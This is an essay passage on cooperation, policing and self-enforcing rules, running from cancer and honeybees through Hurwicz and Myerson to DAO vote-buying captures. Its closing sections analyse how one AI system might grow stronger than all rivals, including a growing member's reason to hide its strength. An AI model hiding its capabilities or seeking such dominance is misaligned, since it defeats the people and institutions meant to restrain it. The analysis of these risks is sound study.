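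Cancer develops when these arrangements fail. A cell whose mutations make it divide faster leaves more descendants within the body, even if they eventually kill the body and themselves. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* (2017) describes two competing levels of selection. Selection among cells tends to break up the organism, while selection among organisms can favour defences against this. For example, damaged cells often destroy themselves, and immune cells kill many abnormal ones. Cancer researchers call these defences "policing" and the cancer cells "cheaters". *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* (2025) traces both terms to the study of animal societies.

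Over many generations, policing made laying eggs a poor reproductive strategy for worker bees, and selection reduced it. Deterrence doesn't work against cancer, because a tumour usually dies with its host and the next one inherits nothing from it. The body can only prevent tumours or destroy them. A few cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils have escaped this shared fate by spreading from one animal to another, and the main transmissible cancer in dogs has outlived its original host by thousands of years.

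Selection also maintains the defences only as far as they help the organism reproduce. This is a common explanation for why cancer is much more frequent in old age.

### When a group can be said to maximise

Colonies with strong policing and bodies with few tumours seem to pursue a goal. In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Gardner and Grafen asked when this description is mathematically justified. They distinguish group selection, in which differences between groups change how common a gene is, from group adaptation, in which groups behave as if they were maximising their own fitness. Group selection can happen without group adaptation. They concluded that a group counts as a maximiser only if its members are clones or, to a lesser extent, if something represses reproductive competition among them.

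The second condition requires the repression to be complete. Suppose four members produce 64 offspring and split them equally, so that each has 16. If one member could raise its share from a quarter to a third by an act that cut the group's output to 60, it would have 20. If no act could change its share, the same act would leave it with 15, and it could do better only by raising the group's output. With clones the shares don't matter, because a gene has the same number of copies in the next generation whichever member produces the offspring.

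Twyman and Gardner (2026) present the result as an extension of the mathematics that lets biologists treat an individual as if it were trying to maximise its fitness. The conditions are open to some dispute. *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* distinguishes two ways of understanding the link between selection and maximisation that have different implications for which groups qualify.

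Honeybee colonies with a queen come close to the second condition, although Cape honeybees show that the repression is incomplete. Human societies meet neither condition, because their members are not clones and most of them can improve their own share in some way.

### Fitness is not welfare

Even a group that meets the conditions exactly maximises its fitness rather than total welfare. Natural selection produced this objective, without any choice by cells or bees, because organisms and colonies that left fewer descendants disappeared. The welfare of the parts matters in this process only where it affects the number of descendants.

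*Melipona* workers kill healthy queens because the colony does not need them. Among meerkats, a dominant female attacks and temporarily evicts a subordinate that is pregnant when she is, and the subordinate usually loses her litter. Ratnieks and Wenseleers count this as enforcement too, and note that coercion typically produces inequality in insect societies but often promotes fairness among people.

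A society that wants to maximise satisfied desires would therefore have to supply the objective that natural selection supplied for the bees. Cloning its members might not align them either. Cells cooperate because selection counts a gene's copies equally wherever they are. But when one of the four agents made twelve copies of itself, each copy had its own desires, and a copy that cares only about its own share competes with the others as much as a stranger would.

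### Why countries are not like colonies

Stewart (2017), in *Evolutionary Possibilities*, asks almost the same question as the LessWrong commenter. He asks whether a society can be set up so that its members, including those who make its rules, advance its goals even when they pursue only their own interests. His condition is "consequence-capture", meaning that every agent receives enough of the benefits and harms it causes. The payments in the pot game met this condition for contributions.

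In Stewart's account, living systems sustain cooperation through a manager, by which he means any set of constraints that can restrain free riders and reward contributors. The manager can be external, like a government, or internal, like genes that every cell carries or norms that every member of a tribe has absorbed.

An external manager may start out as a plunderer, then discover that a steady income from a group is worth more than a single raid and begin to protect the group. Its interests move closer to the group's if it cannot leave for another one. According to Stewart, their interests align fully only when many groups compete so fiercely that a badly managed group soon disappears, along with its manager.

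Human societies lack this last stage. There are fewer than 200 countries, and a country can survive for a long time while its rulers and their supporters take more than they contribute. Powerful groups can therefore use the government to bend the rules in their favour, as the commenter complained. Stewart adds that the problem has grown as societies have become larger and fewer, and would be worst in a single global society with no competitors.

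This explains well why organisms are better protected against capture than countries are, but Stewart overstates how well nature does when he credits non-human organisations with comprehensive alignment. Cancer and the Cape honeybees are clear exceptions. Fierce competition between countries would also select for survival, and a country can become formidable by exploiting a minority efficiently.

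Stewart would rather build constraints on rulers into the society itself, as Magna Carta and elections began to do, than rely on such competition. He considers elections weak constraints because voters choose between a few packages of policies every three or four years, and wealthy groups can influence both the voters and the winners.

He proposes what he calls a vertical market, in which entrepreneurs would design laws and public services and offer them to the groups that would benefit. For example, employers in an industry might vote to buy a training scheme, and each would then have to pay in proportion to its net benefit. Anyone who found a loophole in the existing rules could profit by selling a fix. The market's own rules would be for sale in the same way.

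Stewart makes a verbal argument for this system, and the earlier sections suggest some problems with it. Employers who pay according to their benefit have reason to understate it, and somebody must be able to make the losers of a vote pay. The market could also sell harmful rules, such as an exemption in the pot game. Stewart would let the framework require sellers to reach an agreement with anyone their product harms. If that meant full compensation, nobody would buy the exemption, because it harms the others more than it benefits its holder. But a group that won the vote on who counts as harmed could get its exemption without compensating the others. Stewart wants each level of rules to constrain the one below, with a constitution at the top, but the constitution would need protection too.

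## Rules that protect themselves from those they bind

Members can undermine a constitution like Stewart's by breaking it, or by using its own procedures to change it. Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), deals with rule-breaking. The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could trust the guards he set over his wife.

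### The legal game and the true game

Hurwicz separates two games. The legal game contains only the moves that the rules allow and the outcomes that the rules prescribe. The true game contains every move that the players can actually make, legal or not, and what really follows from each. In the pot game with a fine of 7, an agent whose three neighbours contribute has at least these options:

| Move | Legal? | What the agent ends with |
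|---|---|---|
| Contribute | Yes | 16 |
| Keep the units and pay the fine | Yes | 15 |
| Keep the units and bribe the collector with 3 | No | 19 |
| Keep the units and refuse to pay, if nobody enforces the fine | No | 22 |

Hurwicz rejects the description of a Nash equilibrium as self-enforcing, which economists sometimes use because no player gains by deviating alone. Full contribution is an equilibrium of the legal game, but in the true game, which includes illegal moves, an agent does better by bribing the collector. The description assumes that players consider only legal moves and that somebody carries out the prescribed outcomes. Most of the payment rules described earlier rest on the same assumptions.

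To enforce its rules, a society must make illegal moves less attractive than legal ones. This usually requires guardians, who can also make illegal moves. If a second guardian watches the first, someone has to watch the second, and so on without end. Metanorms, which are rules for punishing members who fail to punish violators, raise the same problem.

Hurwicz offers several solutions. One is to use rules that need no human guardian, such as a ban on leaving a car park by the entrance, enforced by spikes that slash tyres. He considers such devices perhaps the least important solution. He gives more importance to people he calls intervenors, whose own ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power, money or respect to discourage it in others. He thinks such people are rare but do exist, and gives honest judges as an example.

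Elections can work even without intervenors. Suppose the police take bribes and their elected supervisors look away. Voters can dismiss the supervisors, which gives the next ones a reason to control the police. The voters are then the top-level guardians, although the police also guard them. Ambition can have a similar effect. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members passed a share of their bribes to their supervisors, who passed some of it further up. Higher judicial officials broke up the scheme with a sting operation that advanced their own careers.

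The lecture's last part, "Ethics", concludes that lawful behaviour is compatible with rational self-interest, so corruption is not inevitable. But whether a society can enforce a particular rule depends on what its members want, and Hurwicz suggests Prohibition as a rule that American society could not enforce. He also leaves open a conjecture by the economist Paul Samuelson that no decentralised system can successfully provide public goods. The common pot is a public good, so Hurwicz, a founder of the theory of mechanisms, regarded a question very close to the LessWrong commenter's as unsettled.

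His examples also don't explain why voters would take the trouble to find out which supervisors are corrupt and remove them, since each voter would rather leave this to the others. The same dilemma stopped each of three agents from giving up 5 units to block an exemption.

### Why officials might obey

Myerson (2009) developed Hurwicz's theory further in *Fundamental theory of institutions*. Two chess players could grab each other's kings at any moment, but doing so would damage their reputations outside the game. They therefore keep playing the legal game, which is part of a larger game that includes those reputations.

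Hurwicz considered requiring that every illegal move be worse than some legal one, no matter what the other players do. He found this too strict, since even a law-abiding player may have reason to break the rules once everybody else does. Myerson's weaker condition is that each player's best moves are legal as long as all the others keep to legal moves.

Many different sets of rules can meet this condition in the same society. Anyone could write a rival constitution, but other people would treat doing so as treason. People follow the existing constitution largely because they expect others to follow it. Thomas Schelling called a solution that people settle on in this way a focal point. In *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, Myerson argues that ideas of justice can provide focal points too. A set of rules can therefore protect itself without being the best available, just as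 punishment can sustain customs that are not the best available.

The condition also relies on officials to punish offenders, and they need a reason to do it. Gary Becker and George Stigler had calculated how large the reward must be. If an official can gain 3 units from a bribe and has a one in ten chance of being caught, the post must be worth at least 3/0.1 = 30 units in future pay. Myerson therefore expects the people who run basic political institutions to be a highly rewarded elite. A society could recover the cost by selling the posts, but the seller could then profit by convicting honest officials and reselling their posts.

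### Three guardians in a circle

Hurwicz suggested closing the chain of guardians into a circle. Suppose guardian 1 holds the common pot, guardian 2 watches guardian 1, guardian 3 watches guardian 2, and guardian 1 watches guardian 3. Each post is worth 30 units in future pay, and a guardian convicted of an offence loses the post. Guardian 1 could steal 12 units.

Guardian 1 gains 12 units by stealing but loses 30 if guardian 2 reports the theft. Guardian 2 should report it, because guardian 3 would otherwise report guardian 2's silence. But if guardian 3 also stays silent, only guardian 1 can complain, and it won't expose its own theft. Guardian 3 needs another reason to report, such as a reward of 4 units for every report that proves true. With this reward, the circle deters guardian 1 from stealing on its own.

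Suppose guardian 1 offers guardian 2 half of the 12 units. Guardian 3 reports them both, and somebody has to decide whether the report is true. If the three guardians decide by majority, the two partners reject the report by two votes to one and keep 6 units each. They can also dismiss guardian 3 for making a false accusation. If a single report were enough for dismissal, guardian 3 could defeat the pact, but any guardian could also remove an honest colleague by lying. Hurwicz's circle avoids this problem only because he assumes that watching makes the guardians honest.

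Myerson replaces separate pairs of watchers with a court in which the whole ruling group hears the evidence against any member. If the group convicts somebody wrongly, its members stop trusting one another and each starts to abuse their power. In the example, the two partners would then each risk a post worth 30 units to gain 6. The pact benefits them only if they expect their posts to keep their value, which is likely if they have good reason to trust each other. Myerson observes that family, school or personal loyalty has often bound ruling groups together. Those ties help members protect one another from unfair dismissal, but they would help two corrupt guardians just as much.

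Myerson's model of a provincial governor shows why such a court must also watch the leader. The leader cannot observe corruption, only the crises that it makes more frequent. Suppose corruption earns the governor 4 units a year and raises the number of crises from 0.1 to 0.5 a year. To offset the gain from corruption, the leader must cut the governor's promised future pay by 4/(0.5 − 0.1) = 10 units after each crisis. If the governor could get 30 units by rebelling, the promised pay must be at least 40 before a crisis so that it is still at least 30 afterward.

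A governor with 45 units of promised pay should therefore have 35 after a crisis. But the next crisis would reduce that to 25, and the governor would rebel. Myerson's solution is a trial that resets the pay to 40 with a probability of 87.5% and otherwise dismisses the governor with nothing, which gives 35 on average. The leader would rather always dismiss the governor and sell the post again, so other high officials must witness the trial. The leader has to respect their judgement because they too could rebel.

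Myerson explains how a ruling group can hold its members and leader to their promises without an outside judge. The arrangement does not protect people outside the group. Myerson assumes that rivals will replace a group whose members cannot cooperate. But this competition rewards groups for holding on to power, which need not raise total welfare.

### Voting rules that vote for themselves

Even if everyone obeys the law, members can legally replace a good rule with a bad one. The economist Semih Koray asked which voting rules would survive a vote on the voting rule itself. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2006) gives an example with three members and five options.

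| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members 1 and 2 | a | b | c | d | e |
| Member 3 | e | b | c | d | a |

The Borda count gives an option 4 points for each first place, 3 for each second place, and so on down to 0. Option b wins with 9 points, ahead of a with 8. Suppose the members now use the Borda count to choose between keeping it and always following member 1. They compare the two rules by the option each would select, which is b under the Borda count and a under member 1's dictatorship. Members 1 and 2 prefer a, and with only two candidates the Borda count follows the majority, so the members replace it with member 1's dictatorship.

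Koray's theorem, from *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems* (2000), shows that this problem is general. It covers rules that treat all options alike and choose any option that every member ranks first. If such a rule chooses itself against every finite set of rival rules, whatever the members' rankings, it must be a dictatorship.

This is because voting on rules can amount to voting on the options they choose. Suppose a rule chooses x from a long list. For any shorter list that includes x, we can find rival rules that choose each of the other options on it. Voting on the original rule and these rivals is then the same as voting on the shorter list, so the original rule chooses itself only if it also chooses x from the shorter list. Removing losing options must therefore never change the winner. The Borda count fails this test, because without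 c and d, option a would beat b by 4 points to 3. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that essentially only dictatorships always pass it.

Koray and Slinko weaken the requirement by letting a society's constitution exclude some rival rules. If the constitution admits only rules that always choose efficient options, those for which no alternative is better for everyone, one other kind of rule meets the requirement. It always chooses the efficient option that one fixed member likes least. In the example, everyone prefers b to c and d, so the efficient options are a, b and e. If the fixed member is member 1, the rule chooses e. In a vote against the Borda count and member 1's dictatorship, member 1 ranks this rule last, so the rule chooses itself.

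Koray and Slinko point out that this rule is efficient, depends on everybody's opinions and gives nobody an unfair advantage. But its outcome can be terrible for most members, as e is for members 1 and 2.

The theorem covers only rules based on rankings, so it does not apply to a rule that maximises the sum of members' welfare. Suppose members 1 and 2 each value a at 6 and b at 5, while member 3 values them at 0 and 5. The sum-maximising rule chooses b, with 15 points against 12. Member 1's dictatorship would choose a, so in a vote between the two rules the totals are again 15 and 12, and the sum-maximising rule chooses itself. The same holds against any rival, since no rival can choose an option with a higher total. However, the rule works only if members report their welfare honestly and in a common unit, and members 1 and 2 could exaggerate in the vote on the rules as in any other vote.

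### Making a rule harder to change

Koray's test also gives the existing rule no advantage over its rivals, whereas real constitutions usually stay in force until enough members vote to change them. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) study societies that vote on proposals to change the status quo. A voting rule is the number of votes a proposal needs to pass. It is self-stable if no proposal to replace it with another number could win that many votes.

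Members don't know which side they will take on future proposals, but each knows how likely they are to want change. Each gets 1 point if the outcome is the one they favour and 0 otherwise. Suppose three members of a group of five each have a 2/3 chance of supporting a proposal, a fourth has a 1/2 chance and a fifth has a 1/3 chance. To choose between requiring two votes and requiring three, a member need only consider the case where exactly two members support the proposal. In that case, each of the first three is a supporter about 51% of the time, and so slightly prefers to require two votes. The same calculation for other numbers of required votes gives this table.

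| Votes now needed | Who would vote to change the number | New number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | 2 |
| 2 | The fourth and fifth members | 3 |
| 3 | The first three members | 2 |
| 4 | Everyone except the fifth member | 3 |
| 5 | All five | 4 |

No rule is self-stable here, and the group could switch between requiring two votes and three forever. Requiring three votes, which is majority rule, gives the highest expected total welfare because the larger side always wins, but a majority would vote to abandon it.

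Barbera and Jackson's remedy is a separate, stricter rule for amendments. If it takes four votes to change the number needed for ordinary decisions, a group that has majority rule will keep it. They prove that every society has some self-stable constitution of this kind, although a familiar one, such as a simple majority for ordinary business and two thirds for amendments, may be unstable in some societies.

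A supermajority rule is fragile if a simple majority can change it. California once required two thirds of the vote to pass certain school bonds, but in 2000, 53.4% of voters were enough to lower that requirement to 55%.

A strict amendment rule protects bad rules as well as good ones. In the group of five, requiring four votes for an amendment would also preserve the two-vote rule, which has a lower expected total. A high threshold also stops only members who accept the count, and ignoring the result is a move in the true game.

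### Refusing a reform because of what comes next

Members may even reject a change that would immediately benefit all of them. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin examined this in 2012. In their main example, the elite in an absolute monarchy would prefer a constitutional monarchy. But that change would give power to the middle class, which would then introduce democracy, and the elite likes democracy less than absolute monarchy. The elite therefore blocks the reform, and both groups remain worse off than under a constitutional monarchy.

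The same can happen in the pot game. Suppose agent 1 makes the rules and has exempted itself from the fine, as in the earlier example. The other three could raise the pot's multiplier from 1.6 to 2 by managing it better, but only if they controlled the rules.

| | Agent 1 | Each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 makes the rules | 22 | 12 | 58 |
| The others manage the pot and keep the exemption | 25 | 15 | 70 |
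| The others end the exemption | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Everyone would gain from the reform if it stopped at the second row. But once the three control the rules, they gain by ending the exemption. If they end it after one round, agent 1 gets 25 once and 20 from then on, which is worse than 22 every round if its discount factor is above 0.6. Patience therefore keeps the total at 58 here, although it earlier helped the agents sustain cooperation by threatening one another.

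The three could promise agent 1 an extra 3 units a round after ending the exemption. Agent 1 would then get 23 and the others 19 each, so everyone would be better off than before. But nothing would make the three keep this promise once they controlled the rules. Acemoglu and colleagues found that, when members are patient, an arrangement can last because the better alternatives are unstable. A society whose total welfare stays the same for a long time may therefore be far below its maximum.

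### Resisting a ruler together

The political scientist Barry Weingast studied how citizens can hold a ruler to the rules when none of them can do it alone. In his 1997 account, a ruler needs enough support to stay in power, but can break the rules at one group's expense if the others do not resist.

Suppose two groups have 16 units each. The ruler seizes 6 from the first group, keeps 2 and gives 2 to the second group. The seizure destroys the other 2. If both groups resist, they stop the ruler and each lose 1 unit. If only one resists, it fails. The second group ends the round with 15 units if it helps the first group resist, and with 18 if it stands aside.

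The second group may still help the first if it expects to need help later. If standing aside would end the first group's support forever, the ruler could take 6 units from the second group in every later round. Helping is then worthwhile for the second group if its discount factor is at least 1/3. But if the second group expects the ruler to keep favouring it, its best choice is to stand aside every time. Both patterns can last, but total welfare stays at its maximum only when the second group helps.

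The groups also have to agree on what counts as a breach. If they don't, the ruler can choose acts that only the victims regard as violations. According to Weingast, a constitution helps by drawing lines that everyone can recognise, so that each group expects the other to resist when the ruler crosses one. His main example is England after the revolution of 1688, when rival parties agreed on limits to the crown's power.

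A ruler can disrupt this coordination with very little force. Suppose it can imprison only one of four members, and each would resist at a 25% risk of prison but not if prison were certain. The ruler numbers the members and announces that it will imprison the lowest-numbered resister. Member 1 would certainly go to prison for resisting, so it obeys. Member 2 can work this out and knows that it would then be the one imprisoned if it resisted, so it obeys too. The same reasoning applies to members 3 and 4. Basu (2021), in *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*, examines how both leaders and conventions can fail to maintain order, and recommends designing conventions in advance to limit a leader's power.

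### Evolved rules for language models

Researchers have begun to search automatically for rules that keep a society of AI agents productive. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) placed six language-model agents, in two teams of three, on a small grid for 40 turns. Each team had to gather materials for its own building project. The agents could also send messages, give materials away, steal from one another or attack. Every 10 turns, an "Overseer" removed the agent that had contributed least.

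Each society followed a constitution, a short list of written rules in the agents' instructions. Kumar and colleagues gave each one a stability score,

*S* = 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*,

where *P* is the completed share of the projects, *V* is the share of agents still alive at the end and *C* measures attacks and thefts. Negative scores count as 0. The Overseer always removes four of the six agents, so the score cannot exceed 0.6.

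The search began with rules that encouraged sabotage and hoarding. A language model received a constitution and its results, then proposed a better version, which the researchers tested in two simulations. Three populations of constitutions developed side by side for 30 iterations, and every five iterations the best fifth of each moved to a neighbouring population.

| Constitution | Average score | Projects completed | Turns spent on messages and gifts |
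|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoarding | 0 | 26% | 10.2% |
| "Be helpful, harmless and honest" | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The most important evolved rule required agents to deposit any material their team needed before doing anything else. Another let them announce a find only if it contained at least two useful units. Agents with the vaguer rules often spent a turn telling teammates about their materials when they could have deposited them. Kumar and colleagues conclude that specific rules make agents predictable enough to coordinate with hardly any messages.

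The evolved rules had an advantage because the researchers compared all four constitutions in the environment where those rules had evolved through repeated feedback. The reported results also conflict with the published rules of the simulation. Since the Overseer removes an agent every 10 turns, the agents have a total of at most 60 + 50 + 40 + 30 = 180 turns. Each agent gathers one unit per turn, so together they can gather at most 180 units, but completing the reported 91% of the projects would take about 273. Either the description or the figures must be wrong, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

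The agents could not amend their constitution because they had no way to propose a rule or vote on one. Only the search program could change the text, and it could replace any rule regardless of what the agents did, which gave it the power of a super-agent over them. The agents could disobey the constitution, since nothing in the simulation prevented attacks or thefts, but none of them attacked or stole under the evolved rules. However, all six had the same instructions, and Kumar and colleagues did not report adding an agent with other aims to a society that followed those rules.

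## When some members become much stronger than the rest

Kumar and colleagues' six agents had the same abilities as well as the same instructions. Most of the mechanisms described so far work only if members are roughly equal in strength, because they rely on losses that some members can impose on others. A member that grows strong enough can ignore those losses.

### When a threat stops working

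In the pot game, the threat to stop contributing for good after one lapse worked because a lapse brought 22 units once but only 10, instead of 16, in each later round. Now suppose one agent has other resources and would get *v* units a round once cooperation had ended. With a discount factor of δ, it keeps contributing only if

16/(1 − δ) ≥ 22 + *v*δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 6/(22 − *v*).

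| Units per round after cooperation ends | Lowest discount factor at which the agent contributes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 |
| 13 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 0.86 |
| 16 or more | None |

At 15 units, the agent loses only 1 unit a round when cooperation ends, so it must care a lot about the future to pass up a gain of 6 now. At 16, it loses nothing, so the threat of ending cooperation doesn't deter it.

The others can still keep the strong agent contributing by giving it some of what they get. Suppose it would get 18 units a round by itself, and each of the others gives it 1 unit after every round in which it contributes. It then gets 19 a round by contributing. If it stops, it gets 22 in that round and 18 in each round after, so it contributes if δ is at least 0.75. The others end with 15 each, well above the 10 they would otherwise have. The total stays at 64, so in this example the agent's strength changes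 only how the members share it.

This works because the strong agent gets its 18 units from outside the group. Suppose instead that it can seize whatever the others have above 10 units. The others then end with 10 at most, whether they contribute or not, so they have no reason to contribute. Everybody would do better if the strong agent took only 3 units from each of the others, leaving it with 25 and each of them with 13. A patient agent might keep to that, since seizing all it could would bring it 34 units once and 10 from then on, but the others would depend entirely on its restraint.

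### Which groups can rule without breaking up

Millidge stresses the difference between an agent that is "more powerful than anybody" and one that is "more powerful than everybody", and expects coalition politics to take place when an agent is the first but not the second. A coalition against a strong member must also hold together after it wins, because allies can turn on one another once they have removed a common enemy.

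Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin worked out in 2008 which coalitions last. In their model, each member has a fixed amount of power, and a coalition with more than half of the power can expel everyone else for good. Nobody can make binding promises. A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller self-enforcing group with enough power to expel the rest. A single member always counts as self-enforcing, so we can start there and check larger coalitions in order of size.

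Suppose four members have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The strongest has less than half of the 22 units, so it can't rule alone. No one will ally with it, because it could expel any one or two allies afterwards. The other three have 12 units between them, which is enough to expel the strongest and take everything it has. They can then stay together, because although any two could expel the third, the weaker of the two would be expelled next and so won't agree.

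If the strongest member had 13 units of strength instead of 10, it would have more than half of the total and would rule alone. A member that starts at 10 and grows by 5% a month passes the combined strength of the other three in the fourth month. The other three must notice the danger, agree about it and act before then, and the growing member has a strong reason to hide its strength.

Changes among the weaker members also matter. If we raise the third member's power from 5 to 8, it can dominate the members with 3 and 4, so those three are no longer a safe alliance. The members with 3, 8 and 10 now rule together and expel the member with 4. The two strong members could have kept the member with 4 instead of the one with 3, but a weaker partner leaves each of them a larger share of the power. The expelled member would therefore have been safer with 2.5 units of power than with 4.

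A group of four equally strong members is self-enforcing. Three of them could expel the fourth, but two of those three could then expel the third, so no member who might be expelled next agrees to the first expulsion. With five equal members, four can expel the fifth and then stay together, because a group of four is self-enforcing. If all five contribute to the pot and share it equally, their total is 80. The expulsion lowers the total to 74, with 64 for the four and 10 for the outsider.

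The model assumes that a group's power is the sum of its members' power, that expelling someone takes no effort or resources, and that everyone knows how strong everyone else is. Its members want a large share of power and don't care about total welfare. But it does show a weakness in any plan that relies on the rest to restrain the strongest, because the rest must be able to trust one another afterwards.

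### Votes for sale

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its money and rules in programs on a blockchain. Its members decide by vote, usually with one vote for each token they hold. Anyone can buy tokens, so a member can become stronger than the rest by buying more. Budish's costs of securing a blockchain don't protect a DAO from an attacker who buys enough votes to control it, because the attacker breaks none of the blockchain's rules.

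*SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) examines 28 attacks and other incidents involving decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which by one estimate control more than $30 billion. Most of the incidents exploited human or economic weaknesses in how DAOs make decisions, while security audits concentrate on errors in the code. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion for the length of a single transaction and used it to buy two thirds of the votes at Beanstalk, enough to pass a proposal immediately through an emergency procedure.

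Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers* counts at least seven more captures between 9 June and 6 August 2026, with combined losses of about $22 million. Blockaid sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making them look alarming, but Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M* also describes the largest one. Sentora's *Governance as an Attack Surface* covers another, at Term Finance. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* describes an October case in which about $1 million moved, though it relies on a single blockchain researcher.

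| Date | Organisation | What control cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2022 | Beanstalk | The fee on a loan of about $1 billion | About $182 million |
| 9 June 2026 | Token of Power | Just over half of 16,384 tokens | $1.59 million |
| 6 July 2026 | BonkDAO | $4.4 million (Blockaid) or $8 million (Protos) | $20–21 million |
| 15 July 2026 | BarnBridge | About $600 | About $777,000 |
| 17 August 2026 | Term Finance | About $951 | Roughly $7 million |

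At Token of Power, the attacker bought more tokens than all the other members held together. The BonkDAO attacker only had to outvote the members who took part, because a proposal needed votes from just 1% of the tokens to pass. The attacker's proposal was open for about a week, and one of its two listed actions was to send 4.4 trillion tokens to an outside address. According to Protos, the attacker cast 99.9% of the votes, and only six others voted. An adviser to another cryptocurrency project suggested that the DAO was simply functioning as intended.

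Turnout is low because members who read proposals spend their own time to protect everyone. An attacker can exploit the same dilemma by bribing voters. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that small holders can rationally sell their votes cheaply. Suppose 1,000 members each hold a token worth $10, and an attack would make the tokens worthless. A member who thinks they have a one-in-a-thousand chance of casting the deciding vote expects to lose 1 cent by selling it. At 2 cents a vote, an attacker could buy a majority for about $10 and destroy $10,000 of value.

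Capture can also harm people who have no part in the vote. At BarnBridge, the money came from about 50 wallets whose owners had years earlier given the organisation's programs permission to move their funds.

Members have sometimes fought back. In November 2023 an attacker bought tokens in Indexed Finance and proposed to hand themselves control of its funds. The other members narrowly voted this down. A second attacker then bought too many tokens to be outvoted, but the members had already proposed locking the funds away forever, and the vote on that would finish before the attacker's. Neither side wanted the funds locked away, so the attacker withdrew in exchange for about $10,000. Afterwards the members protected the funds by giving control of them to a small group of former contributors.

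Leaving is another defence. In February 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought Steemit, a company with a large holding of tokens in the Steem blockchain. The people who ran the network froze that holding, fearing how he would use it. In March, several exchanges voted with tokens that belonged to their customers and helped Sun's side replace those people. Many members then moved to a copy of the blockchain called Hive, which left out Steemit's tokens. They could do this because software and records are easy to copy, unlike the canal that Ostrom's farmers shared.

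A large token holder isn't always a threat, because it also loses when the organisation does. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* models this trade-off. Suppose, for example, that a proposal needs the votes of half of all tokens to pass, gives a large holder 30 units and destroys 50 units of the organisation's value. Buying a fraction *x* of the tokens pushes up their price and costs the holder 50*x*² units.

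| Share held beforehand | Cost of buying up to half | Loss on its own tokens | Total cost | Worth it for 30 units? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 25 | 33 | No |
| 30% | 2 | 25 | 27 | Yes |
| 70% | 0 | 35 | 35 | No |

A holder with a mid-sized share is the most dangerous, because they have enough tokens to win votes cheaply but too few to bear most of the damage. Data on 570 organisations from July 2020 to September 2024 fit this pattern: deposits grew most slowly where a large holder had an intermediate share. A one-standard-deviation rise in the concentration of votes went with weekly growth about 3.9 percentage points lower. Deposits grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points a week faster in organisations that gave extra votes or returns to members who locked up their tokens. These are correlations, and better-run organisations may be more likely to adopt such rules. Deposit growth is also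 a poor measure of members' welfare.

The captures don't show how often such organisations fail, because uneventful votes go unreported. Many of the attacks depended on settings that the members could have changed, such as letting a proposal take effect at once. A delay gives members time to respond, but only if someone is watching, and whoever holds a power to veto or cancel proposals must be trustworthy.

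### One power or many

The LessWrong participant who disagreed with the commenter thought an intelligence explosion, or the lead-up to one, would make all this irrelevant. If one AI system became a super-agent this way, the other members could no longer restrain it, and the outcome would depend on its goals.

Millidge expects many systems instead, mainly because a runaway requires each gain in intelligence to make the next at least as easy, and he thinks most returns in the real world diminish. He also points to plankton, which compete fiercely in much the same water without any single species replacing the rest. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less for others, and the more common a species becomes, the more other species gain by evolving to counter it.

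Whether an early lead grows or shrinks depends on how much a system's ability speeds up its further improvement. Suppose a system with ability *x* improves at a rate proportional to *x*^*p*, and a leader starts 10% ahead of a follower. If *p* is 0.5, the lead shrinks to about 1% by the time the follower has grown a hundredfold. If *p* is 1, the leader stays 10% ahead. If *p* is 2, the leader's ability grows without limit by the time the follower has grown elevenfold. No real system can grow without limit, but with such returns a small early lead would decide the outcome. Nobody knows the value of *p* for AI research, and it could change as chips or experiments become the bottleneck.

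Even in the middle case, one member could become stronger than the rest combined. Suppose ability doubles every four months and translates directly into strength. A leader six months ahead is then 2.8 times as strong as each follower, slightly weaker than three equal followers together. A leader seven months ahead is 3.4 times as strong as each follower, and so stronger than all three together.

Public comparisons in September 2026 showed no company far ahead of the others. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its general index and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53, while Xiaomi reported 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model that anyone can download. This is only weak evidence for the plural view, because index scores don't measure power, companies can keep their strongest models to themselves, and a company with more chips can run more copies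 of its model.

The comparison with plankton is weaker still, because Millidge himself describes how AI could weaken a limit on conquest. Conquest has usually provided the resources for further conquest, yet no ancient empire took over the world. He attributes this to the difficulty of controlling subordinates. A pharaoh had to send a general, who might want the throne for himself. An AI system could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it, or merge with its rivals. Millidge accepts that a single power may be the final outcome, since it would be irreversible.

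That conclusion follows only if the danger stays high enough. If a plural society has a 1% chance of collapsing into a single power each century, it has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 centuries. If the chance starts at 1% and halves every century, the society has about a 98% chance of lasting forever. A plural society therefore needs defences that improve over time, and the DAO record is not encouraging on this point.

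Millidge argues that competition produced human values in the first place, so he questions the common fear that, if many systems survive, competition would strip away every value that doesn't help an agent to compete. Kindness and friendship make cooperation possible, anger leads members to punish cheats, and envy helps to keep any one member from becoming too powerful. He expects something similar among AIs if they have roughly equal power, gain from trade, need to guard against cheating, remember past behaviour and can communicate. They must also have limited computing power, because an agent that could work out exactly when theft would benefit it would have no use for a rule against stealing.

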